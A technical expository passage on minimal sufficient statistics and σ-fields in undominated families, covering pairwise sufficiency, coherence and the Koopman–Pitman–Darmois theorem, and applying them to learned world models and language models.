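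In the family built from $E$, the proviso always holds. Take any sufficient field $\mathcal C$, let $\kappa$ be the conditional probability of a positive number given $\mathcal C$, and let $F$ be the set of positive $y$ with $\kappa(y)=\kappa(-y)=\tfrac12$. $F$ is a Borel subset of $E$, and $E$ is not Borel, so some $y$ in $E$ lies outside $F$. The field $\mathcal C$ must separate this $y$ from $-y$, since otherwise $\kappa$ would be $\tfrac12$ at both. By Burkholder's theorem, $\mathcal C\cap\mathcal A_y$ is also sufficient, and it is strictly smaller than $\mathcal C$.

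So one can always shorten a sufficient summary in this family. In the sticky coin example, by contrast, each flip was a latent that nobody could shorten, but neither flip determined the other.

The sufficient fields do have a common core. Consider a Borel set $D$ that contains both or neither of $y$ and $-y$ for every $y$ in $E$. Every member of the family gives $D$ probability 0 or 1, so the conditional probability of $D$ given any sufficient field is $1_D$, and $D$ belongs to that field. No other event belongs to all the fields $\mathcal A_y$, so these sets form the largest field contained in every sufficient field. This core isn't itself sufficient, because it would then be a minimal sufficient field, and this family has none.

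The gap affects estimation. An unbiased estimator is a function of the data whose average under each member of the family equals the quantity of interest. It is optimal if no other unbiased estimator has a lower expected loss under any member, for any convex measure of error. According to a theorem in *Partially complete sufficient statistics are jointly complete* (2013), the optimal unbiased estimators for any family generate a field that is contained in every sufficient field. If that field is not sufficient, some quantity has an unbiased estimator but no optimal one.

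For the family built from $E$, that field is exactly the common core, and the probability of a positive number has no optimal estimator. An unbiased estimator $g$ must satisfy $g(y)+g(-y)=1$ for $y$ in $E$, and it must equal 1 at $y$ and 0 at $-y$ for other positive $y$. The best choice on $E$ would be ½, but then $g$ would not be measurable, because $E$ is not a Borel set. Any unbiased estimator therefore has a value other than ½ at some $y$ in $E$. Changing it to ½ at that $y$ and at $-y$ reduces the error under $m_y$ and affects no other member.

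Counting every set as an event would solve the problem for some families but is impossible for others. If every set of nonzero numbers were an event, $E$ would be measurable, and the field that merges all its pairs would be minimal sufficient. Pitcher (1965), in *A More General Property Than Domination for Sets of Probability Measures*, considered this remedy for another family, made up of the point masses on $[0,1]$ and the distributions with densities. The remedy works for the point masses alone but not for the whole family, because length does not extend to every set. Adding all distributions with densities to the family built from $E$ creates the same obstacle. Single points have probability zero under the new members, so each $\mathcal A_y$ is still sufficient and the non-existence proof is unchanged.

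An undominated family can still have a minimal sufficient field. For Pitcher's family on $[0,1]$, Hasegawa and Perlman show that the full Borel field is minimal sufficient. The family includes a point mass at every point of $[0,1]$, so the conditional probability of an event $A$ given any sufficient field must equal 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere. Every event therefore belongs to every sufficient field, and the minimal one does not compress the data at all.

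### More information can destroy sufficiency

In a dominated family, any summary more detailed than a sufficient one is also sufficient. Densities that are measurable with respect to the smaller field are measurable with respect to the larger one, so the larger field is sufficient by the factorization theorem. *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* claims that, for any family, every field between a sufficient one and the full field of events is sufficient. Burkholder showed in 1961 that this is false in general, answering a question from Bahadur.

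For an example using the set $E$, let the family now contain the mixture $m_y$ for every positive $y$. The absolute value $|x|$ is then sufficient, because given $|x|$, both signs are equally likely under every distribution in the family. Its field consists of the Borel sets that are symmetric about zero. Let $\mathcal C_E$ be the larger field of Borel sets that contain both or neither of $y$ and $-y$ whenever $y$ is not in $E$.

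For $y$ in $E$, the single point $\{y\}$ is an event in $\mathcal C_E$, so the conditional probability of a positive number must be 1 at $y$. For other positive $y$, the field doesn't distinguish $y$ from $-y$, and the conditional probability is ½. A single function with these values would again make $E$ a Borel set, so $\mathcal C_E$ is sufficient only when $E$ is Borel. Since most sets of positive numbers are not Borel, most of the fields this construction produces are larger than a sufficient field but not sufficient themselves.

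The extra information does no harm, because a statistician can ignore it and use $|x|$. But sufficiency also requires one rule that gives the distribution of the remaining detail under every member of the family. Given $\mathcal C_E$, no detail remains when $|x|$ is in $E$, and the sign remains when it isn't. A rule that covers both cases has to determine whether $|x|$ is in $E$, but the set of $x$ for which this holds is not an event.

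Adding a real-valued measurement never causes this problem. Suppose a field is sufficient, with conditional probabilities $\kappa_B$, and someone also learns which of the events $C_1,\dots,C_k$ has occurred, where exactly one of them must. If the answer is $C_i$, the new conditional probability of $B$ is

$$\frac{\kappa_{B\cap C_i}}{\kappa_{C_i}},$$

which is still the same for every member. One can add countably many events in stages, and the conditional probabilities converge, under every member, to a limit that doesn't depend on the member either. A real-valued statistic $U$ adds only the countably many events "$U$ is less than $q$" for rational $q$, together with whatever these generate. The lecture notes also state that a sufficient statistic remains sufficient when one pairs it with another statistic with values in a Euclidean space, and this claim survives without domination. The enlargement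 from $|x|$ to $\mathcal C_E$ is different because it adds uncountably many single points with no countable list of events behind them.

### Combining two sufficient fields

The join of two fields is the smallest field that contains both. Burkholder found that the join of two sufficient fields can fail to be sufficient, so combining the information in two adequate summaries can give an inadequate one. A small geometric example shows how.

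The sample space is the two diagonals of the plane, without the point where they cross. For each positive number $a$, the family contains the uniform distribution on the four points $(\pm a,\pm a)$. A set is an event if it differs by at most countably many points from the empty set, one whole diagonal, or both diagonals.

The events that are symmetric under left-right reflection form a sufficient field, because the conditional probability of $B$ at a point, given this field, is the average of $1_B$ at that point and at its mirror image. The reflection swaps the diagonals, so the conditional probability of the rising diagonal is ½ everywhere. The events that are symmetric under top-bottom reflection form a sufficient field for the same reason.

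A symmetric event can't contain nearly all of one diagonal and almost none of the other. Every event in either field is therefore countable or has a countable complement, and the same is true of their join. The join also contains every one-point set. For example, $(a,a)$ is the only point in both the left–right pair $(\pm a,a)$ and the top–bottom pair $(a,\pm a)$. The conditional probability of the rising diagonal given the join must therefore be 1 at each point of the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. No function with these values is measurable with respect to the join, because the rising diagonal and its complement are both uncountable.

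This example depends on its unusual collection of events. On a Euclidean sample space with the usual Borel events, the join of two sufficient fields is always sufficient. Countably many events generate all the Borel sets, and their conditional probabilities given a sufficient field $\mathcal C$ generate a smaller field $\mathcal C'$. Taking limits shows that the conditional probability of every other event is also measurable with respect to $\mathcal C'$, up to null events. An event in $\mathcal C$ equals its own conditional probability, so $\mathcal C$ and $\mathcal C'$ agree up to null events. Joining $\mathcal C$ to another sufficient field is therefore equivalent to adding countably many events to that other field, which preserves sufficiency.

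### Distinguishing points and settling events

Information can be measured by the points it distinguishes or by the events it settles, and these two measures can differ. *Partially complete sufficient statistics are jointly complete* shows this with the family of all point masses on the real line and the field of sets that are countable or have a countable complement. The field contains every single point, so it distinguishes all possible data, but it is not sufficient. Sufficiency would require the conditional probability of a half-line to be 1 on the half-line and 0 off it, which is impossible here because a half-line is neither countable nor the complement of a countable set.

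The factorization theorem does not apply in the same example, because the densities are taken with respect to counting measure, which assigns to each set its number of points and is not σ-finite on the real line. The density of $\delta_y$ is 1 at $y$ and 0 elsewhere. Each of these densities is measurable with respect to the field, so the theorem would imply that the field is sufficient if it applied.

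A mismatch can also occur in the other direction, when a statistic distinguishes points but determines no events except the trivial ones. Bahadur's *Statistics and Subfields* allows any function of the data to be a statistic, measurable or not. The field of a statistic $f$ then consists of the measurable events whose occurrence depends only on the value of $f$. Suppose the data are one reading from the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$, with no unknown parameter, and $f$ reports whether the reading lies in some set that has no well-defined length. Neither that set nor its complement is an event, so the field of $f$ contains only the certain event and the impossible one. This is the minimal sufficient field, but $f$ isn't a minimal sufficient statistic, because a constant is sufficient and $f$ is not a function of a constant.

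In 1972, Dieter Landers and Lothar Rogge published two counterexamples showing that minimality for statistics differs from minimality for σ-fields. Rogge's *The relations between minimal sufficient statistics and minimal sufficient σ-fields* (1972) covers the general relationship between the two.

For measurable real-valued statistics on a Euclidean sample space, however, the two properties coincide even without domination, because every sufficient field equals, up to null events, the field generated by some real-valued statistic.

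## Pairwise sufficiency and conditions weaker than domination

A field is pairwise sufficient if it is sufficient for every pair of members of the family. Sufficiency requires that, for each event $B$, a single function $\kappa_B$ gives the conditional probability of $B$ under every member, while pairwise sufficiency allows the function to differ from pair to pair. The two properties coincide in a dominated family, but an undominated family can have fields that are pairwise sufficient and not sufficient. Several conditions weaker than domination ensure that the functions for the pairs can be combined into one function for the whole family.

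### From two members to a dominated family

Let $\mathcal C$ be pairwise sufficient, and let $P_1,P_2,\dots$ be a countable list of members. For an event $B$, let $\kappa_{ij}$ be a $\mathcal C$-measurable function that gives the conditional probability of $B$ under both $P_i$ and $P_j$. Basu and Cheng (1981), in *A Note on Sufficiency in Coherent Models*, combine such functions into

$$\kappa=\inf_i\,\sup_j\,\kappa_{ij}.$$

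If the functions are arranged in a square grid, every function in row $n$ is a version of the conditional probability of $B$ under $P_n$, and so is the supremum of the row. The infimum of column $n$ is also a version. The function $\kappa$ lies between this infimum and the supremum of row $n$. Under $P_n$ these bounds are almost surely equal, so $\kappa$ is a version of the conditional probability of $B$ under every $P_n$. A pairwise sufficient field is therefore sufficient for every countable subfamily.

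If the family is dominated, the lemma of Halmos and Savage gives a list with the same null events as the whole family. For any other member $P$, adding $P$ to the list and repeating the argument gives a function $\kappa'$. Since $\kappa$ and $\kappa'$ agree almost surely under every $P_n$, the event on which they differ is null for the whole family, including $P$. So $\kappa$ is also the conditional probability of $B$ under $P$, and $\mathcal C$ is sufficient.

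### Two undominated counterexamples

One counterexample is the family of fair mixtures and point masses built from the non-Borel set $E$. The intersection of all the merging fields $\mathcal A_y$ consists of the sets common to all the sufficient fields.

This intersection is sufficient for any countable subfamily. Given an event $B$, let $\kappa$ equal $\tfrac12(1_B(y)+1_B(-y))$ at $\pm y$ for each mixture $m_y$ in the subfamily, $1_B(x)$ at $x$ for each point mass $\delta_x$ in it, and 0 elsewhere. This function is nonzero at only countably many points, so it is Borel, and it takes equal values at $y$ and $-y$ for every $y$ in $E$. But the intersection is not sufficient for the whole family, which has no minimal sufficient field.

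*Sufficiency and pairwise sufficiency in standard Borel spaces. II* (Ramamoorthi, 1982) gives an example that uses only Borel sets. The data are a point $(u,v)$ in the unit square. For each $t$ between 0 and 1, the family has a member $P_t$ that is uniform on the vertical line $u=t$. It has one more member, $Q$, that is uniform on the diagonal. The summary is $u$ alone.

To compare $P_t$ with $Q$, let $\kappa(t)$ be the length of the part of $B$ on the line $u=t$. For any other $u$, let $\kappa(u)$ be 1 if $B$ contains $(u,u)$ and 0 otherwise. This works for both distributions because $u=t$ has probability zero under $Q$. However, no single $\kappa$ works for all the members together. If $B$ is the diagonal, $\kappa(u)$ must be 0 for every $u$, because the line through $u$ meets the diagonal in a single point, but $Q$ requires it to be 1 for almost every $u$. The summary is therefore pairwise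 sufficient but not sufficient. It becomes sufficient if it also records whether the point lies on the diagonal.

### Coherence, compactness and localizable measures

Hasegawa and Perlman's coherence condition excludes this kind of failure. Suppose each member $P$ is assigned a measurable function $f_P$ with values between 0 and 1. The assignment is pairwise consistent if, for every two members $P$ and $P'$, some measurable function equals $f_P$ almost surely under $P$ and $f_{P'}$ almost surely under $P'$. The family is coherent if, for every pairwise consistent assignment, a single measurable function $f$ equals $f_P$ almost surely under $P$ for every member $P$. Hasegawa and Perlman stated the consistency hypothesis for countable sets of members, but by the grid argument, pairs are enough.

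Every dominated family is coherent, by the same argument that showed pairwise sufficiency implies sufficiency for such families. Every discrete family is also coherent. A family is discrete if each member is concentrated on countably many points, every point has positive probability under some member, and every set is an event. To construct $f$ for a discrete family, let $f(x)$ equal $f_P(x)$ at each point $x$, where $P$ is any member that gives $x$ positive probability. The choice of $P$ doesn't matter because the functions $f_P$ agree in pairs, and $f$ is measurable because every set is an event. Basu and Cheng also take the union of a dominated family and an undominated discrete family on disjoint spaces. The union is coherent but neither dominated nor discrete.

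The family built from $E$ is not coherent when the events are the Borel sets. Let $f_P(x)$ be the probability of the single point $x$ under $P$. These functions agree in pairs, but a common $f$ would equal ½ on $E$ and its mirror image and nowhere else, so it would not be measurable. Pitcher's family on $[0,1]$ consists of the point masses and the distributions that have densities. It is not coherent either, because with the same choice of $f_P$, a common $f would be 1 at every point and 0 at almost every point. But this family has a minimal sufficient field, the full Borel field, so a minimal sufficient field can exist without coherence.

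Pitcher's 1965 condition was compactness. In one equivalent form, it requires the measurable functions with values between 0 and 1 to form a compact set, where two functions are close if their integrals over finitely many events, under finitely many members of the family, nearly agree. Compactness turned out to be equivalent to coherence, which Hasegawa and Perlman had described as slightly weaker.

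Compactness and coherence are also equivalent to a form of domination in which the dominating measure need not be σ-finite. A measure is localizable if every collection of events with finite measure, however large, has an essential supremum, meaning an event that contains each event in the collection, up to measure zero, and lies inside every other event that does so. The union is an essential supremum for a countable collection, but an uncountable union may not be an event. Yamada (1976), in *Pivotal measures in the case of weak domination*, calls a family weakly dominated if some localizable measure has the same null events as the family and every member has a density with respect to it. He credits F. R. Diepenbrock's 1971 thesis with proving that weak domination and compactness are equivalent, and Ramamoorthi credits Diepenbrock with the equivalence for coherence too.

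Counting measure on the real line is localizable if every set is an event, because any union of events is then an event. It is not localizable if only Borel sets are events. If $E$ is a set that is not Borel, an essential supremum of the single points in $E$ would be a Borel set containing $E$, so it would also contain a point outside $E$. Removing that point would leave a smaller Borel set that still contains $E$, so no essential supremum exists.

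### Existence without a construction

Pitcher stated that every compact family has a minimal sufficient field, but his construction of that field leaves the choice of densities open, and Hasegawa and Perlman gave a counterexample to the construction using three uniform distributions on intervals. The right densities are obvious in that example, but Hasegawa and Perlman saw no way to specify them on a general space with no topology. They instead took the intersection of all the sufficient fields that contain the family's null events and showed that it is sufficient when the family is coherent.

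By Burkholder's theorem, the intersection of any two of these fields is also in the collection. Let $B$ be an event. For each field $\mathcal U$ in the collection, all members of the family share a conditional probability $\kappa_{\mathcal U}$ of $B$. Krickeberg's convergence theorem for martingales applies here because any two fields in the collection contain a third. As the fields shrink, the functions $\kappa_{\mathcal U}$ therefore converge in mean under each member $P$ to a limit $f_P$. They also converge under an equal mixture of any two members $P$ and $P'$, so one function matches both $f_P$ and $f_{P'}$. Since this holds for every pair, coherence gives a single $f$ that matches all the limits.

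It remains to check that $f$ is measurable with respect to the intersection. For any given $\mathcal U$, $f$ agrees under each member separately with a $\mathcal U$-measurable function. Hasegawa and Perlman prove that, because $\mathcal U$ is sufficient, $f$ is then $\mathcal U$-measurable up to events that are null for the whole family. Since $\mathcal U$ contains those events, $f$ is $\mathcal U$-measurable. This holds for every $\mathcal U$, so $f$ is measurable with respect to the intersection and is the conditional probability of $B$ given it. The intersection is therefore sufficient and, up to null events, lies inside every other sufficient field.

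Their 1973 version uses a slightly different argument that relies on a false lemma. According to the lemma, sufficient fields for a dominated family that shrink in this way have a sufficient intersection even if they omit null events. A counterexample uses a family with two members, uniform on $[0,1]$ and on $[2,3]$. For each finite set $F$ in $[0,1]$, the field that merges $x$ with $x+2$ for every $x$ in $F$ is sufficient, because only finitely many points are affected. The intersection of these fields merges every $x$ in $[0,1]$ with $x+2$, so it does not distinguish the two members and is not sufficient. The existence theorem still holds, because the argument through the functions $\kappa_{\mathcal U}$ does not use the lemma. Hasegawa and Perlman published a correction in 1975.

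The proof does not identify any event in the minimal field or give a procedure for finding one. Hasegawa and Perlman thought a constructive proof was unlikely.

### A construction from supports

*Neyman Factorization and Minimality of Pairwise Sufficient Subfields* (Ghosh, Morimoto and Yamada, 1981) gives a construction for families whose members have supports. A support of $P$ is an event $S_P$ that has probability one under $P$ and whose $P$-null subsets are null under every member of the family. In a weakly dominated family, every member has a support, which is the event where its density is positive.

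Supports remove the ambiguity that defeated Pitcher. Fujii (1989), in *On the smallest pairwise sufficient subfield in the majorized statistical experiment*, writes the field as the one generated by the functions

$$\frac{dP}{d(P+P')}\;1_{S_P\cup S_{P'}}$$

for all pairs of members. Outside the two supports the function is zero, and inside them any event that is null under both $P$ and $P'$ is null under every member. Each function is therefore fixed up to a null event of the family. For the three uniform distributions, the density of the first against the sum of the first two is now zero on the third interval, and the construction yields just the three intervals.

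Ghosh and colleagues proved that this is the smallest pairwise sufficient field that contains a support of every member. It need not be sufficient. For the point masses on the real line, with every set an event, it consists of the countable sets and their complements, so it omits the half-line of positive numbers. In a coherent family, a pairwise sufficient field becomes sufficient when we add every event that, for each pair of members, matches some event already in the field up to an event null under both. In the example, this adds the half-line, since for any two point masses some countable set matches it. Enlarging the smallest field with supports in this way gives the minimal sufficient field. Ghosh and colleagues used their field to give a simple proof of Hasegawa and Perlman's existence theorem.

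Supports also explain why the factorization theorem fails for counting measure. *Neyman factorization theorems in the case of non-equivalent dominating measures* (Yamada, 1981) shows that with a localizable dominating measure, the densities factor in the usual way exactly when the field is pairwise sufficient and contains supports. With a σ-finite measure, this condition is equivalent to sufficiency. With counting measure on an uncountable set, it is weaker than sufficiency, and the field of countable sets and their complements satisfies it.

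### No smallest field without supports

There may be no smallest pairwise sufficient field. For the point masses on the real line, a field is pairwise sufficient exactly when it separates every two points. For any number $a$, the field generated by all the single points except $a$ consists of the countable sets that omit $a$, together with their complements. This field still separates $a$ from any other point $b$, because $\{b\}$ is an event that contains $b$ but not $a$.

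Fujii proved that no strictly smaller field is pairwise sufficient. But choosing another number $c$ gives a different field with the same property, and any event in both fields contains both or neither of $a$ and $c$. A smallest pairwise sufficient field would lie inside both fields, so it could not separate $a$ and $c$. Ghosh and colleagues showed that every uncountable discrete family has infinitely many minimal pairwise sufficient fields and no smallest one. By contrast, Burkholder proved that if a sufficient field contains no strictly smaller sufficient field, it lies inside every other sufficient field.

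When the members have no such indivisible points, the answer depends on which sets count as events. One of Fujii's examples has normal distributions with mean zero and any variance, each on some vertical line in the plane. Suppose the only events are measurable subsets of countably many vertical lines, and the complements of such sets. A smallest pairwise sufficient field then exists. One still exists if countably many disjoint regions are added as events, but not if the added events are the horizontal bands of points within distance $r$ of the horizontal axis, for each positive rational $r$. With the bands, the distance from the axis can be determined on one chosen line without including that line as an event, so the chosen line has the same role as $a$.

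### Euclidean data and the size of infinite sets

On a Euclidean space, the weaker conditions add little to domination. Ramamoorthi cites a 1972 theorem of Rogge that a coherent family is dominated whenever countably many events generate all the others. A counting argument suggests why. An undominated coherent family has uncountably many disjoint events that are not null, and every subcollection has its own essential supremum. This gives at least $2^{\aleph_1}$ events, where $\aleph_1$ is the smallest uncountable cardinal, but countably many generators produce at most $2^{\aleph_0}$, the number of real numbers.

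The two counts conflict only if $2^{\aleph_1}$ is larger than $2^{\aleph_0}$. This inequality follows from the continuum hypothesis, which says that there are exactly $\aleph_1$ real numbers, but not from the usual axioms of set theory. Ramamoorthi's statement of the theorem needs such an assumption but doesn't include one. If the continuum hypothesis is false and Martin's axiom, another principle that the usual axioms leave open, is true, then for any set $K$ of $\aleph_1$ real numbers, every subset of $K$ is the intersection of $K$ with a Borel set. Any function from $K$ to $[0,1]$ then extends to a Borel function on the line, so the point masses at the members of $K$ form a coherent family. This family is undominated because $K$ is uncountable.

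The existence of minimal fields can depend on the same axioms. Fix a set of $\aleph_1$ positive real numbers, and let the data be a number from this set or its negative. The events are the Borel sets restricted to these possible values. Under the continuum hypothesis, some subset of the chosen positive numbers is not an event, and it can take the place of $E$ in a family with no minimal sufficient field. Under Martin's axiom and the negation of the continuum hypothesis, every subset is an event, so no such $E$ exists.

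Hasegawa and Perlman doubted that anyone would find a significantly more general condition for existence than coherence. But Michaletzky (1991), in *Sufficiency in the non-weakly dominated case*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for families that are not weakly dominated.

Ramamoorthi responded to Rogge's theorem by relaxing coherence. The members are indexed by a parameter $\theta$, for example in a Euclidean space, and their probabilities vary measurably with $\theta$. Weak coherence requires a common $f$ only when the functions $f_\theta(x)$ are jointly measurable in $\theta$ and $x$, which excludes assignments that follow a non-Borel set of parameters. The family on the unit square is weakly coherent although it is undominated. If countably many events generate a pairwise sufficient field in a weakly coherent family, the enlargement by events matched for each pair is sufficient.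 For the square, this enlargement adds the diagonal. Ramamoorthi shows that no enlargement is necessary if every member is discrete, so any pairwise sufficient real-valued statistic is then sufficient.

### Comparing two hypotheses, or countably many

A pairwise sufficient summary is sufficient for any countable list of hypotheses, so a reasoner with such a list gets the same likelihood ratios, and the same posterior probabilities for any prior on the list, from the summary as from the full data. In the family built from $E$, this reasoner can use the intersection of the merging fields, which is smaller than every sufficient field. The summary doesn't depend on the list, so the reasoner can keep it when adding a hypothesis. However, the reasoner must revise the function $\kappa$, which depends on the list, to reconstruct the probabilities of the discarded detail.

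Suppose a family of distributions grows in stages, and at each stage $n$ a possibly different field $\mathcal B_n$ is sufficient for the members so far. Hille (1997), in *A Heredity Property of Sufficiency*, proves that the terminal σ-field contains a field sufficient for the whole family. An event belongs to the terminal σ-field if, for every $n$, the fields from stage $n$ onwards jointly determine it.

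When a prior is spread over uncountably many hypotheses, a pairwise sufficient statistic can lose information the reasoner needs. On the unit square, a reasoner comparing the diagonal with one particular line $u=t$ can almost surely tell them apart from $u$ alone, by checking whether it equals $t$. Now give the diagonal a prior probability of ½ and spread the other ½ evenly over all the vertical lines. The coordinate $u$ is uniform either way, so after seeing it the reasoner still gives the diagonal a probability of ½, whereas the full data point would almost surely have settled the question.

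## Which learned world models meet the conditions, and how far the minimal statistic compresses

Every world model that runs on a digital computer belongs to a dominated family, so it has a minimal sufficient statistic. However, this statistic may compress the data very little. For many families it discards only the order of the observations, and for some very flexible ones it discards nothing.

### Checking a learned model for domination

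A language model gives probabilities to finite strings of tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. There are countably many such strings, so counting measure on them is σ-finite and dominates any set of distributions over them. This holds however many parameters the model has, even if they are real numbers.

If the data are continuous or never end, a countable family is enough. A network that stores its weights in a fixed number of bits has finitely many possible settings, and the average of their distributions dominates them all. The family of all computable environments is also countable, because each is a distribution over endless sequences of symbols whose probabilities some program can calculate to any accuracy, and programs are finite strings. A mixture that gives each distribution positive weight dominates the family, although no algorithm can list them all.

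Countable families also avoid the problem of choosing densities. The likelihood map sends each data point to its likelihood as a function of the parameter, ignoring constant factors. Fraser and Naderi point out in *Minimal sufficient statistics emerge* that this map is always minimal sufficient for a countable family. If the prior gives every member positive probability, one can compute the posterior from this function and recover the function from the posterior, so the posterior is also a minimal sufficient statistic.

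Domination can fail only if both the data and the family are uncountable, as with an idealised network that has real-valued weights and outputs. If the network adds normally distributed noise to its output, volume dominates the family. Without noise, domination can fail, as it does for a generator that turns a random number $z$ into the point $(\theta,z)$, where $\theta$ is a weight. Each value of $\theta$ puts all the outputs on a different vertical line. These uncountably many lines are disjoint, so the family is undominated. The family of point masses on the real line is undominated for the same reason.

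### Coins flipped for ever

Undominated families of this kind can still have a useful minimal statistic. One example is the family of coins with every bias $p$ from 0 to 1, where the data are an endless sequence of flips. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of heads converges to $p$ with probability one under the coin with bias $p$. The events "the fraction of heads converges to $p$" are disjoint for different $p$, so the family is undominated for the same reason as the lines.

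Let $L$ be the limiting frequency, and let $P_p(B)$ be the probability of an event $B$ under the coin with bias $p$. Define

$$\kappa_B=P_L(B),$$

the probability of $B$ for a coin whose bias equals the observed frequency. Under any one coin, $L$ is almost surely constant, so learning it changes no probabilities, and the conditional probability of $B$ is $P_p(B)$. This almost surely equals $\kappa_B$, whose formula does not involve $p$. The limiting frequency is therefore sufficient.

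$L$ is also minimal. Every coin gives probability 0 or 1 to any event that depends only on $L$, so every sufficient field contains these events, up to null events, as in the family of fair mixtures and point masses. The same argument shows that the first coordinate is minimal sufficient for the generator.

A minimal statistic can therefore exist without either domination or coherence. To see that the coins are not coherent, let $E$ be a non-Borel set of biases, and assign the constant function 1 to the coins in $E$ and 0 to the rest. For any two coins, a single function matches both assignments almost surely, because the limiting frequency distinguishes the coins. A function $f$ that matched every assignment almost surely would have average 1 under the coins in $E$ and 0 under the others. But the average of a measurable function varies measurably with $p$, so $E$ would be a Borel set, and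 hence no such $f$ exists.

*Extreme Point Models in Statistics* (Lauritzen, 1984) treats the coins as one case of a general theory. Bruno de Finetti proved that every distribution over infinite sequences of heads and tails that is unaffected by reordering is a unique mixture of coins with fixed biases. The coins are the extreme points, the distributions that are not mixtures of others. In any model of this type, the parameter is a function of the complete data. Lauritzen adds that one cannot tell from a single infinite sequence whether its limiting value was fixed or random. Someone who watched Alice's coin forever would learn its bias but could not confirm her uniform prior.

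### Minimal statistics that discard little or nothing

If a sensor measures a continuous state without noise, each state gives a point mass, and only the full data are sufficient. With normal noise, volume dominates the family of distributions, but the minimal sufficient statistic for a single reading is still that reading. Compression is possible only when several readings come from the same state, because their mean is then sufficient.

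The family of all computable environments is dominated, but it allows no compression either. For any two different strings of the same length, some computable environment gives the first probability 1 and the second probability 0, because some program always outputs the first. Their likelihoods are therefore not proportional, so the minimal statistic is the whole string.

Less extreme families let us discard the order of the observations. A joint distribution is exchangeable if reordering the observations leaves it unchanged. Papadatos (2022) proved in *Order statistics from exchangeable random variables are always sufficient* that the sorted list of observations, called the order statistic, is sufficient for all exchangeable distributions on $n$ real numbers.

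*Minimal sufficiency of order statistics in convex models* (Mattner, 2001) gives a condition under which the order statistic is minimal sufficient for $n$ independent observations, so they cannot be compressed further than their sorted values without losing information. It holds when the family of distributions for a single observation is dominated and convex, so that every mixture of two members is also a member, and when every sufficient summary of a single observation allows that observation to be recovered. To see why, consider a mixture of $n$ densities from the family with adjustable weights. The joint density of the observations is a polynomial in the weights, and its coefficients, taken over all choices of densities, determine the observations up to order. One of Mattner's examples is the family of all distributions on the line that have a density and a median of zero. For this family,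 any estimate or test from which the sorted observations cannot be recovered loses information about the distribution.

The order statistic can still be small. For a million coin flips, it amounts to the number of heads, which takes about 20 bits instead of a million.

### The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

A useful summary should keep the same number of coordinates as data accumulate. Georges Darmois in 1935, and E. J. G. Pitman and Bernard Koopman in 1936, found that if observations are independent and identically distributed, and their range of possible values doesn't depend on the parameter, such a summary exists essentially only for exponential families.

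With smooth densities the proof is short. Suppose each reading has a positive density $f_\theta$ on the real line, and a continuously differentiable statistic with $D$ coordinates is sufficient for $n$ readings, where $n>D$. Fix a reference value $\theta_0$ and let $r_\theta(x)=\log\big(f_\theta(x)/f_{\theta_0}(x)\big)$. Because the readings are independent, the log-likelihood ratio of the whole sample is the sum

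$$r_\theta(x_1)+\dots+r_\theta(x_n),$$

and the statistic determines this sum for every $\theta$.

Suppose $D+1$ of the functions $r_\theta$ were linearly independent, even after adding constants. With all but $D+1$ readings held fixed, the corresponding sums would determine the free readings in some small region, and so the statistic would determine them too. But a smooth map from $D+1$ dimensions to $D$ merges whole curves of points. At most $D$ of the functions can therefore be independent, which gives

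$$r_\theta(x)=\eta_1(\theta)T_1(x)+\dots+\eta_D(\theta)T_D(x)-B(\theta).$$

This is an exponential family, and the $D$ sums $\sum_i T_j(x_i)$ are sufficient for any number of readings.

The theorem needs the summary to be somewhat smooth because a measurable function can pack any list of real numbers into one, as a commenter objected on Wentworth's post *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*. Continuity is not enough, because a continuous real-valued function of $n$ variables can be one-to-one almost everywhere. J. L. Denny described such a function in 1964. In *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families* (1974), Hipp proved the theorem for one-number summaries that are locally Lipschitz, meaning that within any small region the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the data.

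The condition on the range is also necessary. For the uniform readings with an unknown centre, the smallest and largest readings are always sufficient, but the distributions do not form an exponential family. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys left this condition out of his version of the theorem.

Every dominated family has a minimal sufficient field, so *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) is wrong to state that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for exponential families. The theorem limits only the number of smooth coordinates.

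Many standard families fall outside that limit. In *Minimal sufficient statistics in location-scale parameter models*, Mattner (2000) studied the family of all shifted and stretched versions of a single density $f$, where $\log f$ is locally integrable. He showed that either $\log f$ is a polynomial of degree less than $n$, or the sorted list of $n$ readings (the order statistic) is minimal. For the normal distribution, $\log f$ is quadratic, so the sample mean and variance are enough for three or more readings. For the Cauchy distribution, $\log f$ is $-\log(1+x^2)$ plus a constant, which is not a polynomial, so the sorted list is minimal for every $n$.

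A family can also fall between these cases. Mattner's 2001 paper describes a normal density multiplied by a periodic function and then shifted by an unknown amount. If the period is 1, the fractional parts of the readings, together with the sum of the readings, are sufficient. Adding 1 to one reading and subtracting 1 from another changes neither the fractional parts nor the sum. The sorted list is therefore not minimal, even though the family is usually not exponential.

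Tokens are discrete, so arguments from smoothness don't apply to them. In *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, Denny (1972) studied families of distributions that give every point of a countable sample space positive probability. A set of language models is such a family if each observation is a whole document. Denny showed that if the family is not exponential, there is an infinite set of samples, of the form $A_1\times\dots\times A_n$, on which every sufficient statistic distinguishes any two samples that differ in more than order.

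A finite set of models is always exponential when every document has positive probability, but this guarantees little compression. With $m$ models, the $m-1$ log-likelihood ratios against one of them can serve as the functions $T_j$. A network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so this list of statistics would be far longer than any data set.

### Observations that are not independent

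World models seldom treat observations as independent. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* extends the theorem to continuous variables in a sparse causal model, where each variable interacts directly with at most $k$ others. If a summary with $D$ coordinates is sufficient, fewer than $k^2D$ variables can depart from the exponential form. In a circuit of NAND gates, for example, $k$ is 6, so fewer than $36D$ variables can. Wentworth therefore expects most abstractions to have exponential form. This assumes that low-dimensional summaries exist, which the theorem doesn't establish.

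The forum post *KPD is a weak obstruction* argues that independence is an unnecessary assumption and suggests summarising exchangeable data by the sums of their first $m$ powers. But $n$ readings generally require $n$ such sums, and the post uses fewer by assuming that the inference depends only on the first $m$.

The post is right that the theorem does not cover some dependent families. Suppose a batch of readings is normal with mean zero, and all the readings share a variance drawn from an unknown distribution. The readings are dependent and their joint distributions need not form an exponential family, yet the sum of their squares is sufficient. This follows from a lemma in Mattner's 2001 paper, which shows that two families have the same sufficient fields if they have the same convex closure (the family plus all mixtures of its members and their limits). The batches are mixtures of independent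 normal samples, for which the sum of squares is sufficient, so it is sufficient for the batches too.

### Different families, different minimal statistics

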